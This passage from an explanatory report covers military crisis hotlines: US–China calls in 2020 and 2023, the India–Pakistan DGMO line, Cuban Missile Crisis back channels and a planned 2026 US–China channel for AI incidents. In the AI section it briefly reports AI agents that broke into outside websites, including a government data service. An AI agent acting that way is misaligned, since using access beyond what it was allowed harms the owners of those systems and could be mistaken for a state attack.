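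On 30 October, four days before the election, Milley called General Li Zuocheng, the head of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department, and told him that the United States was not going to attack. In September 2021, after the call had become a scandal in Washington, Milley testified to Congress that intelligence had led American officials to believe the Chinese were worried, and that the defense secretary had directed him to speak to Li. He recalled telling Li that tensions would build before any war, that officials would call back and forth, and that he would call Li himself.

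Freeman and McFarland count this as a successful use of the defense telephone link. Li took the call and, as far as anyone outside China can tell, it went well. But there is no public Chinese record of what Li or his superiors believed before and after the call, and a similar gap exists for Kosygin in 1967. The election also passed a few days later without an attack, which alone would have ended the fear of an October surprise.

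In 2020, somebody had to tell the Americans that the Chinese were afraid before Milley could do anything about it, and the Chinese did not say so on the hotline. A government may be reluctant to admit its fear to the enemy it is afraid of. Retired officers and academics could mention it at little risk to anyone, and then a serving general could answer through an official channel. Neither contact would have been as useful without the other.

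### Competing explanations

Beijing took Milley's call in 2020 and refused Austin's in 2023. Any account of Chinese behavior ought to explain both.

The phrase "seatbelts for speeders" sums up a common Chinese objection to hotlines. Beijing wants American ships and aircraft to stop operating close to the Chinese coast. On this view, if a hotline makes these operations less likely to lead to war, the Americans will continue them and may take more risks, as a driver might drive faster with a seatbelt on. The objection also holds that a code of conduct would imply the operations are legitimate. Fortune describes a related suspicion that Washington wants a hotline to talk its way out of the consequences of a provocation.

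The objection is reasonable from Beijing's point of view. Ending the surveillance flights would be the surest way to prevent another EP-3 collision, and a phone line lets Washington avoid discussing that. Washington replies that the flights are legal and that ending them under pressure would mean giving up a right. The objection also fits the 2020 case fairly well, since Milley wasn't asking China to tolerate anything. It fits 2023 less well, because the balloon was a Chinese aircraft over American territory, so China was the one acting dangerously, if either side was. But the ministry's complaint about international norms suggests that Beijing saw the shootdown as the provocation and Austin's call as an attempt to play it down.

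Another explanation is that Chinese strategists see crises as opportunities. Some have written about using them to show resolve, gain an advantage or create leverage for later negotiations. Freeman and McFarland trace a Chinese military concept of "escalation control" back about 25 years, and say that the current version, "effective control", can include deliberate escalation. A government that wants to worry its rival has little reason to use a hotline that would reassure it. Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the region, complained more simply to senators in February 2023 that Beijing opened and closed the channels to show whether it was pleased with Washington.

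Ratner's version fits 2023 very well. The bargaining theory fits more loosely, because it is hard to say what China was bargaining for. In 2020 China had nothing to gain from a crisis it dreaded. But the theory could explain almost any outcome, since a refused call can be read as a bid for leverage and an accepted call as a sign that there was no leverage to gain. To test it, someone would have to say in advance which crises Beijing hopes to exploit.

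Some Chinese scholars point to unequal power instead. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas the United States and China are not, and that the weaker side cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritizes building its ability to retaliate and keeping its forces secret over reassurance. On this view, the Cold War hotline depended on what Thomas Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", which China and the United States do not share equally.

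This may explain why China was slow to agree to channels, but it can't explain why Beijing answered in one year and not in another, because the balance of power hardly changed between 2020 and 2023. Weakness also didn't stop Moscow from accepting the hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. If anything, a weaker state has more reason to want to know whether an attack is coming, and China's behavior in 2020 is consistent with that.

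Finally, Chinese officials may be unable to talk. American officers some way down the chain of command can make decisions and discuss them in real time. The Chinese system sends information and instructions downwards, and a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government might face accusations of foreign influence. So nobody speaks until the top leaders have consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and agreed on a response, which can take days. Sedney's staffers, who always promised to check, seem to have been in this position.

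The leadership's need for time to decide probably explains much of the early silence in most crises. Austin called within hours after the balloon was shot down, when Wei was probably not yet free to talk. But if the leadership had only needed time, it would have had Wei call back once it had decided. Instead, the ministry announced five days later that the call had been unwelcome. In 2020, the fear had been building for some time before Milley called, so the leadership could have decided beforehand how Li should respond, although no Chinese source confirms that it did.

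Chinese officials tend to say that Washington is working on the wrong problem. They want to stabilize the whole relationship by addressing what they call the root cause of its instability, which is that the United States does not accept China's political system or respect its "core interests", Taiwan above all. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the point about core interests in September 2026, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement that presents the official Chinese view. He also said that the two militaries should keep up a regular dialogue. A hotline would not resolve the dispute over Taiwan, but Washington and Moscow wanted one because they expected their own quarrel to continue, and they set it up without settling that quarrel first.

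A simpler explanation, which Freeman and McFarland also mention, is that the two governments disagree about what counts as a crisis. This covers both cases better than any of the accounts above. Beijing seems to have talked in 2020 because it thought military action might be imminent and wanted to know what the Americans intended. In 2023 it was angry but not afraid, and Austin had nothing to say that it wanted to hear. If this is right, the record is less alarming than it looks, because most of the calls China refused were not the kind hotlines exist for.

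Still, an explanation of two cases after the fact is weak evidence, and the Belgrade bombing fits it less well. An attack on its embassy should have made Beijing want to know what Washington intended, but Jiang refused to talk for days. He may have been waiting for his colleagues to agree on a line, or already sure that the bombing was deliberate. A collision near Taiwan could leave Chinese leaders both furious and frightened, and the 2020 call is weak evidence that they would answer.

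### Talking about talking

Beijing has been more willing to negotiate than its record of unanswered calls suggests. At the White House on 24 September 2026, President Xi Jinping said the two militaries should "improve mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention", according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on the subject as soon as possible. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which closely follows the White House's list of results, does not mention the memorandum.

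Kommersant's *SCMP* cites South China Morning Post sources as saying that the memorandum was China's idea and that Beijing was keen on it. It was delayed because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department could not agree on how much it should cover. The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two sides were still negotiating on 16 November.

This does not fit the view that Washington wants to talk and Beijing doesn't, but it would not surprise Freeman and McFarland. In their view, Beijing values such negotiations as a way to repair relations after a crisis, and Americans should not mistake this for a wish to talk quickly during the next one. They suggest putting more effort into contacts that Beijing is less likely to cut off, such as quiet regular meetings, Track-2 forums and a nonpartisan coordinator who would stay on from one president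 to the next. Their precedent is the talks that began under Eisenhower, when the two governments did not recognize each other. These were reportedly little more than "structured shouting matches", but they continued until Kissinger's visit to China in 1971 and get some credit for reducing the risk of war. Freeman and McFarland also like Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text-only line, partly because a Chinese officer could receive a message on it without having to say anything.

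### The AI-incident channel of 2026

The newest channel is for accidents involving AI. In Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They agreed on the channel in September, during Xi's visit to Washington.

The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". The White House added that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". Asked about this by reporters,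 the Chinese foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept using its own. The difference is probably harmless, but the two governments use different names for a technology whose accidents they may one day need to explain to each other quickly.

Christopher LaRoche gave an example in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of what the channel might be for. OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data service. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche as writing that if one country's agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Mistaking such an accident for an attack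 would be an honest misperception of the kind the negotiators of 1963 had in mind, though caused by a runaway program rather than a runaway missile.

A government that blamed an AI program for a cyberattack would be harder to believe than one that said it had launched a single missile by accident. Nobody would start a war with one missile, but states break into each other's networks all the time, and a government that got caught could find it convenient to blame a program. The government may also be slower to learn what happened. A president can ask his own air force what it has launched, but an AI company may take a while to discover what its agents have done, and longer to tell the government.

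Very little else is settled, at least in public. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the November talks that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its AI models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do after an alert. Nor had either given a deadline for replying. The 48 hours that the defense telephone link allows would be far too long if an AI agent were still running uncontrolled in a power company's network.

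The choice of staff matters because calls on the older lines went unanswered. Bessent has led the AI talks for the United States, and according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade. The two men meet often and have kept talking while the military channels opened and closed, which favors using their offices. But if a Chinese power grid went down, mostly soldiers and intelligence officers would decide whether it was an attack. A duty officer who may not speak until the top leadership has decided would be no more useful on this line than on the older ones, unless his only job were to receive notices and pass them up.

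The two governments have published little about the November talks. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi called for more communication about the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", among other things. The account does not mention the incident channel, and the White House had published no account of its own by the following day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

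Bessent told CNBC after the trip that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that, as of late November, neither government had explained how it would work.

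By the end of November, there appeared to be no public report that the AI dialogue had held a separate session or that a usable incident channel existed. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

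## What has the India–Pakistan military hotline achieved?

India and Pakistan have fought four wars since 1947, three of them over Kashmir, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. But their armies have shared a working hotline for more than fifty years, with a scheduled call every Tuesday. Officers have used it to arrange several ceasefires and a withdrawal, though it is much harder to find a case in which a call changed what either side believed about the other's intentions.

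### Who speaks, and what they can settle

The line connects the two armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs), one in New Delhi and the other at Pakistani army headquarters in Rawalpindi. Kanwal dates it to December 1971, when the third India–Pakistan war ended. For nearly twenty years the officers used it irregularly. According to Singh (2014) in *Hotline Communication*, they began weekly calls only after December 1990. By then, two crises in four years had alarmed foreign governments as well as their own. Singh says the line was modelled on the one between Washington and Moscow, but the resemblance is loose because that line carried text and this one is a telephone.

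Onmanorama (2021) reports that the DGMOs rarely speak to each other, and that brigadiers usually make the weekly call and pass on complaints about ceasefire violations. In serious cases, the governments summon each other's diplomats instead.

The two countries' directors general of military operations can agree on when to stop firing, how to withdraw troops and what to do about a stray aircraft. They have no authority over whether to fight, the dispute about Kashmir or India's charge that Pakistan sponsors militants there. They met in person in December 2013 because their prime ministers had told them to.

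Indian and Pakistani officers rarely need an interpreter on the hotline, because both sides speak English and spoken Hindi and Urdu are close enough for conversation. This avoids most of the delay and error that translation brings. Anil Bhatt, India's director general of military operations (DGMO) during a standoff with China in 2017, did not have this advantage with China. According to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*, India needs an interpreter to talk to the Chinese military at any level, and China has no officer equivalent to the DGMO.

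Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto set up a separate line between the prime ministers in 1989. Their successors let it lapse and revived it more than once, and have seldom used it in a crisis. In 2004 the two governments agreed on a line between their foreign ministries, to prevent misunderstandings that might lead to nuclear war. Officials usually say it links the foreign secretaries, who are the senior career diplomats, although Sethi (2024), in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*, says it links the foreign ministers, and Singh says it links the ministers' deputies. Below the DGMOs, local commanders have telephones to deal with people who cross the border by mistake. In 2014 they used them to find and return an Indian border guard whom a river had swept into Pakistan.

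### From Brasstacks to Balakot

In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an enormous exercise called Brasstacks in Rajasthan, near the Pakistani border. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Pakistan saw it as a major provocation and perhaps the prelude to an attack, and mobilized its own forces. By January the two armies were facing each other along the border. If India planned only an exercise, Pakistan's fear was an honest misperception. The two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) had had a hotline for fifteen years, but Singh writes that they did not use it then or in the Kashmir crisis of 1990. A call might not have been enough during Brasstacks, since Pakistani officers would probably also have wanted to see some of the Indian troops go home.

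In 1999, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Singh says the DGMOs used the hotline sporadically at best during the fighting. But General V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, says in his memoir, which both Sethi and Open Magazine draw on, that the army deliberately kept up the Tuesday calls and told the cabinet's committee so. If a Tuesday fell on a public holiday, the officers spoke the next day. Malik was in a better position to know than Singh, and his account is more detailed.

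The Pakistanis at first feigned ignorance of the intrusion, and began to talk of "defusing the situation" only after India started using its air force. Malik nevertheless found the calls useful, because they gave him an idea of how the Pakistanis were thinking. He could hear that they were becoming more eager to end the fighting, whatever they said about who had started it. This is some evidence that one side can learn about the other's intentions over the line. But India learned this from a change in tone after weeks of fighting, and sharing a language did not help India detect the original lie.

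Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee also called his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, more than once on their own hotline. Two unofficial go-betweens, the Indian journalist R. K. Mishra and the retired Pakistani diplomat Niaz Naik, carried messages between the two leaders but did not produce a settlement.

The DGMOs were most useful once Pakistan had decided to withdraw. Vajpayee told Malik of the decision, and a day later the Pakistani DGMO, Tauqir Zia, called his counterpart, Nirmal Chander Vij, to arrange the details. They met on the Indian side of the border, where Vij produced captured maps marked with Pakistani unit boundaries and Zia cursed whoever had drawn them. The two officers also exchanged information about prisoners and the dead.

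In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and India fully mobilized its army for the first time in thirty years. On 8 January the DGMOs held their weekly call as usual. Official sources told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the two officers did not see "any gathering of war clouds". That was probably reassuring, but the armies stayed mobilized until the autumn. *The 2021 India-Pakistan Ceasefire* (Clary, 2024) attributes Pakistan's concessions to Indian threats and American pressure.

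The crisis of February 2019 began when a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Indian aircraft struck what India called a militant camp near Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan struck back, and its forces captured an Indian pilot. Prime Minister Imran Khan wanted to talk to Narendra Modi but, according to Sethi, sent word through diplomats rather than using the hotline. The crisis ended soon after Pakistan released the pilot, and several foreign governments claimed part of the credit. Clary's account of how the crisis ended does not mention the DGMO line.

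### Ceasefires by telephone

The hotline's most visible achievements are the ceasefires along the Line of Control. Clary compares these ceasefires using Indian counts of alleged Pakistani violations, because Pakistan does not routinely publish its own counts.

| DGMOs' agreement | What came before it | Firing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Seven months of public and secret diplomacy. Pakistan's prime minister had announced a ceasefire two days earlier | From nearly 3,000 violations in 2003 to single digits in 2004–06 |
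| January 2013 | A flare-up on the line | Lower for about six months |
| December 2013 | In September the prime ministers had told the DGMOs to find a way to restore the ceasefire | Little lasting effect |
| May 2018 | Talks between national security advisers, and a pause in Indian operations in Kashmir for Ramadan | From over 250 a month to under 40, then back to nearly 300 in 2019 |
| February 2021 | Reported secret talks, and a conciliatory speech by Pakistan's army chief | From 380 in January to none in March |

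The DGMOs used the same line each time and made much the same promise, but the results ranged from near-total quiet to almost no effect, so something else must explain the difference. Clary thinks a ceasefire lasts when senior leaders in both capitals want it and at least one country has another enemy to worry about. In 2003, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, was facing militants at home who tried to kill him twice in 11 days that December. By 2021, India had been moving troops to its border with China. Five cases are not many, and when a ceasefire holds, it is easy to conclude afterwards that the leaders wanted it.

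In 2003 the officers turned a politician's announcement into an order that took effect at midnight and named the sectors it covered. They can also stop small fights from growing. Clary explains that much of the firing along the Line of Control has no larger purpose. Bored soldiers take shots at the other side, or a sentry fires at a noise in the dark. If someone dies, his side retaliates, and within days the two armies may be using artillery. An officer may prevent this by telling his counterpart that a burst of fire came from one nervous post. But from 2014 to 2017 the firing got worse even though the hotline was open, because neither government made stopping it a priority.

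### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew 124 kilometers into the country and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging houses but killing nobody.

India almost certainly did not use the DGMO line to warn Pakistan. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Indian officials shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches but did not call on the army hotline. Pakistan's military spokesman also said there had been no contact at DGMO level, according to UrduPoint. India acknowledged the accident on 11 March, after Pakistan had made it public. The next day, the Pakistani government asked why India had not informed it immediately, according to its Press Information Department's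 *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022).

The evidence on the other side is a report by the Indian website ThePrint, whose anonymous source claimed India had told Pakistan well before the Pakistani announcement. The source would not say when India did so or whom it told. A researcher at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad replied that no Indian government statement mentioned any such notice. The researcher was arguing Pakistan's case, but Sethi, who is Indian, also concludes from what is publicly known that nobody activated the hotline. She adds that Pakistan could have called to ask.

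The flight lasted only minutes, so a warning during it would have been of little use, but a call straight afterwards could still have mattered. Bloomberg's sources said Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested something was amiss. If they were right, Pakistan corrected its own belief without India's help, and it may have had little evidence to go on. Pakistani officials said they had picked up the missile near Sirsa, whereas Indian officials placed the launch near Ambala, almost 175 kilometers away. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* judges the Indian version more likely.

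CIA analysts thought in 1961 that a hotline message would be easiest to believe if a single missile had escaped control. India and Pakistan had a working hotline when this happened, but they did not use it to explain the launch. One reason may be that the air force fired the missile but an army officer had the telephone, so someone would have had to think of telling him. Embarrassment may also have played a part. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of missile tests would not have prompted a call, because it covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles.

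### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them Hindu tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, and Pakistan denied involvement. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) describes what followed.

Early on 7 May, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It called the strikes "non-escalatory" and stressed that it had hit no military targets. Indian officials later said that their DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, had tried to explain this to his Pakistani counterpart after the strikes, but that the Pakistanis had rebuffed him. Pakistan said its air force had shot down five Indian jets, a figure it later raised to six. Over the next two days both sides used drones, missiles and artillery. On the night of 9–10 May India attacked Pakistani air bases, including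 one in Rawalpindi, close to military headquarters, and Pakistan responded with strikes on Indian bases.

At 3:35 pm Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani DGMO, Major General Kashif Abdullah, spoke to Ghai over the hotline. Indian officials say that Abdullah called and that the two men agreed on the date, time and wording of an understanding. Firing and air intrusions were to stop at 5 pm. President Trump announced the ceasefire on social media at 5:25 pm, apparently also Indian time, and both governments then confirmed it.

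Within hours India accused Pakistan of violating the agreement. On 11 May the Indian military sent Pakistan a hotline message warning of a "fierce and punitive" response to any further violation. Pakistan denied any violations, according to Dawn's *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks* (2025). On 12 May the DGMOs spoke again, discussed their commitment not to fire "a single shot", and agreed to consider reducing the number of troops near the border. In later contacts they agreed to return troops gradually to the positions they held before 7 May. In September, Crisis Group reported that the line was still active and that both militaries wanted a more permanent way of calming future clashes.

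India, Pakistan and the United States have given different accounts of who brought about the ceasefire. India says that Pakistan asked for it and the two militaries arranged it without mediation. *Modi to Trump* (Kapoor, 2025) quotes the Indian foreign secretary as saying that Modi told Trump this in June 2025. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif of Pakistan said his military had responded to a call from the Indian side, and thanked Trump for his leadership. Trump said that American mediation had achieved the ceasefire, and claimed to have used trade as an incentive. All three had reasons for their accounts, since India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, Pakistan welcomes it, and Trump wanted the credit.

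The seemingly conflicting accounts of the telephone call may be compatible. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, quote the Pakistani military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, as saying that the Indians asked for a ceasefire after 8 and 9 May. "We told them we will communicate back after our retribution," he said. Pakistan retaliated early on 10 May. If Chaudhry was telling the truth, the call that afternoon could have been Pakistan's promised reply. Each side could then say that the other had asked, though India does not admit to an earlier request.

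The United States probably played a substantial part in stopping the fighting. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been calling both sides since it began, and Vice President J. D. Vance called Modi after the White House received intelligence about a possible "dramatic escalation". Crisis Group considers the American intervention the most influential. The leaders had very likely decided to stop before the two DGMOs spoke, but the officers' call still mattered because someone had to set the time of the ceasefire and pass the order down.

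### Has a call ever changed a belief?

The best candidate for a hotline success is a small incident on 23 October 2011, when an Indian military helicopter strayed about 20 kilometers into Pakistani territory in bad weather and the Pakistanis forced it to land near Skardu. The Indian DGMO contacted his counterpart's office and explained. Singh writes that the hotline discussions, together with diplomatic efforts, "convinced" Pakistan that the intrusion was inadvertent. *Pakistan sends back Indian helicopter after refueling* (Mir and Phadnis, 2011) reports that the Pakistanis refueled the helicopter and sent it back with its four crew members before sunset.

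The call may not have been what convinced Pakistan. Pakistan had the helicopter and its crew and could check the weather itself, and Indian diplomats were making the same case in Islamabad. Nor did anyone claim that Pakistan had mistaken one helicopter for the start of a war. Still, the explanation came quickly from an officer in a position to know, and Pakistan could check it. The 2022 missile accident was similar but more dangerous.

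In the larger crises, there was often no false fear of attack for a DGMO to remove. In late April 2025 Pakistan said it had credible evidence that India was planning an attack, and it was right. India mainly fears attacks by militants. When a Pakistani officer says that his army had nothing to do with an attack in Kashmir, his Indian counterpart cannot check this, and he may remember that Pakistan at first denied its soldiers were fighting at Kargil.

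This problem has become more serious since May 2025. Indian officials now suggest that they will treat any terrorist attack on Indian territory as an act of war by Pakistan. Pakistani officials point out that militants of any origin could therefore start a war by staging an attack, which would mislead India's leaders into blaming Pakistan. Pakistan's DGMO could truthfully deny that his troops had taken part, but he might not know what his country's intelligence service had done, and India would have little reason to believe him. Crisis Group recommends that the two governments also set up a discreet channel at the highest political level and keep it open between crises.

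## Have informal intermediaries done better?

The officers on the India–Pakistan line can't speak for their governments' intentions, and the leaders, who can, have seldom used their own line in a crisis. One way around this is a back channel, which is confidential contact outside the regular diplomatic service, often through a trusted individual such as a journalist, an intelligence officer or a president's brother. The retired officers who passed on Chinese fears in 2020 were a back channel, as were Naik and Mishra during the Kargil fighting. The Cold War cases are better documented, because archives in Washington and Moscow have released separate records of some of the same conversations. Historians who compare the two records can sometimes tell whether a contact replaced a false belief with a truer one.

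### Bolshakov's assurances

Georgi Bolshakov was a colonel in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, who worked in Washington as a press attaché. In May 1961 an American reporter, Frank Holeman, introduced him to Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. The two met more than 40 times over the next 15 months, according to Usdin (2018), *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing*. Robert Kennedy took no notes, and the brothers dismissed FBI warnings that Bolshakov was a professional spy.

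Private requests to President Kennedy could get results. When Khrushchev asked him, reportedly through Bolshakov, to withdraw American troops from Thailand, Kennedy acted within 24 hours. In August 1962 Kennedy told Bolshakov that, as a friendly gesture, he had stopped aerial inspections of Soviet ships heading for Cuba. Bolshakov flew home the next day and passed this on to Khrushchev, who was secretly preparing to put nuclear missiles on the island.

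Bolshakov then misled the Kennedys. According to an editors' note to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), he assured them that Khrushchev would send no offensive weapons to Cuba and would do nothing disruptive before the congressional elections in November. The president believed this and told the American public that the weapons in Cuba were defensive. He eventually learned otherwise from U-2 spy plane photographs. The Soviet ambassador, the foreign minister and the news agency TASS had all told him much the same thing, but Bolshakov's friendly manner made the falsehood more convincing, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that "we had also fooled ourselves".

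An honest go-between is no help to the recipient if his own government has deceived him. Bolshakov may not have known he was lying, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, apparently didn't. On the evening of 23 October, the day after the president revealed the missiles on television, Robert Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy to complain. His *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) records that Dobrynin still knew of no missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin asked why the president hadn't used their confidential channel before going public. According to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), Robert Kennedy replied that there was no point if even the ambassador had no reliable information.

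The Americans also caused confusion that day. Holeman and another journalist, Charles Bartlett, met Bolshakov at Robert Kennedy's request, and both suggested that the United States might remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) argues that the president had not authorized the suggestion. He was willing to discuss the Jupiters only after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw. His brother may have misunderstood him, the journalists may have garbled the point, or Bolshakov may have misheard it. The condition had mostly disappeared by the time Bolshakov's reports reached Moscow.

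On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, and many in Washington thought he was preparing for a long dispute. According to The American Interest, Bolshakov's reports probably did a great deal to prompt the demand, along with a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann proposing the same trade. That is plausible, though Khrushchev had resented the Jupiters for years and could have thought of the demand on his own.

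### An offer Moscow had not made

On Friday, 26 October, John Scali of ABC News had lunch with Alexander Feklisov, who ran the KGB's Washington station. Scali went straight to the State Department with what he took to be a Soviet offer. The Soviet Union would remove its missile bases under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba.

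Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the proposal was the first concrete offer from Moscow. In a vaguer letter that arrived the same afternoon, Khrushchev promised only that ships bound for Cuba would carry no arms. The president's advisors read the letter and the supposed offer together, and concluded that Khrushchev was ready to remove the missiles. That evening Scali told Feklisov, on the "highest authority", that Washington saw real possibilities in the proposal.

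In fact, Moscow had not proposed anything through Feklisov. Fursenko and Naftali (1995), in *Using KGB Documents*, compared Scali's account with the cables in the KGB's files. Feklisov reported that Scali was the frightened one and had come up with the idea himself. Feklisov didn't take it for an American offer either. He had to explain in his cable who Scali was, which he would hardly have needed to do if his superiors had chosen Scali as a channel.

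The cable also arrived too late to matter. It reached Moscow at 2:20 on Saturday afternoon, nearly a day after Khrushchev sent his first letter. The KGB took an hour to decipher and summarize it, and it then sat in the KGB chairman's office for four more hours. By the time the foreign ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had already made his demand about Turkey. Usdin blames the delay in Washington on Dobrynin, who he says would not let the KGB bypass his own negotiations. Fursenko and Naftali cite Feklisov's explanation that he did not hurry to report the lunch because he expected nothing to come of it.

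This contact led Washington to believe falsely that Khrushchev had offered specific terms through Feklisov. Luckily, the terms were close to those Khrushchev accepted two days later. If he had wanted something quite different, the Americans might have accused him of going back on an offer he had never made. They came close to doing so on Saturday, when Scali met Feklisov again and scolded him for the new demand about Turkey.

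### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin

The president used his brother Robert, not Scali, to settle the crisis. On the evening of 27 October, after a Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba, he sent Robert to talk to Dobrynin at the Justice Department.

Dobrynin described the meeting that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). He reported that Kennedy was very upset and kept repeating that time was short. Kennedy told him that the United States would bomb the bases if it had to, that the Soviet Union would undoubtedly strike back somewhere in Europe, and that millions would die. If the Soviet Union removed its missiles, the president would promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. The president could remove the missiles there in four or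 five months, but could say nothing in public because NATO would be furious. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, but called this a request, not an ultimatum.

Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, gives a different version, in which he told Dobrynin there could be no quid pro quo and merely mentioned that the president had long wanted the Turkish missiles gone. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, sets the accounts side by side. At a 1989 conference in Moscow, the president's former speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, admitted that Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" about the deal and that he had cut this when editing the book.

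The two men also left conflicting records of a meeting on 30 October, when Kennedy handed back a letter from Khrushchev that referred to the deal. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy told Rusk he had repeated to Dobrynin that there could never be any deal over Turkey. Dobrynin wrote in his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962) that Kennedy had confirmed the "understanding" but refused to put it in even the most secret letter, because such a document might surface one day and ruin his political career. Dobrynin's account is easier to believe, because Sorensen's admission supports it and Kennedy had good reason to keep the deal out of American files.

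The meeting could have corrected Khrushchev if he was wrong about how soon the Americans would attack or whether Kennedy would ever give up the Jupiters, because Kennedy's message contained better information on both. The warning seems to have been sincere. Two days later Kennedy told two of his military chiefs that he had decided that Saturday night to begin air strikes the following Tuesday, although he may have wanted to seem tougher to them than he was.

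Khrushchev had already told his colleagues he would give in before Dobrynin's cable arrived, according to The American Interest. A summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) also suggests that he probably assumed Kennedy's patience was at an end. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, who first published the cable in English, give the meeting more credit, arguing that Kennedy's frankness and the Turkish concession worked where threats alone might have failed. But the cable arrived too late to have caused Khrushchev's decision. It more likely confirmed his fear of an attack and made him hurry.

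In his memoirs, Khrushchev also described Robert Kennedy warning that the American military might overthrow the president. In Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy mentions only generals who were "itching for a fight". Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood or twisted the remark. Khrushchev was paraphrasing from memory years later, so nobody can tell whether he believed it at the time. If he did, the meeting had given him a false belief about who controlled the American forces.

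### Privacy and deniability

Robert Kennedy could speak frankly because nobody else was listening. Lebow and Stein were struck by his admission that the Soviets would retaliate in Europe, since this made the American threat less credible. He could hardly have said it in public, and a public offer to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey would have caused a row in NATO. Secrecy also let the president make this concession to Khrushchev while the Kennedys misled their allies and the American public about it. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* describes how President Kennedy told former president Harry Truman "We rejected that" when they discussed a trade.

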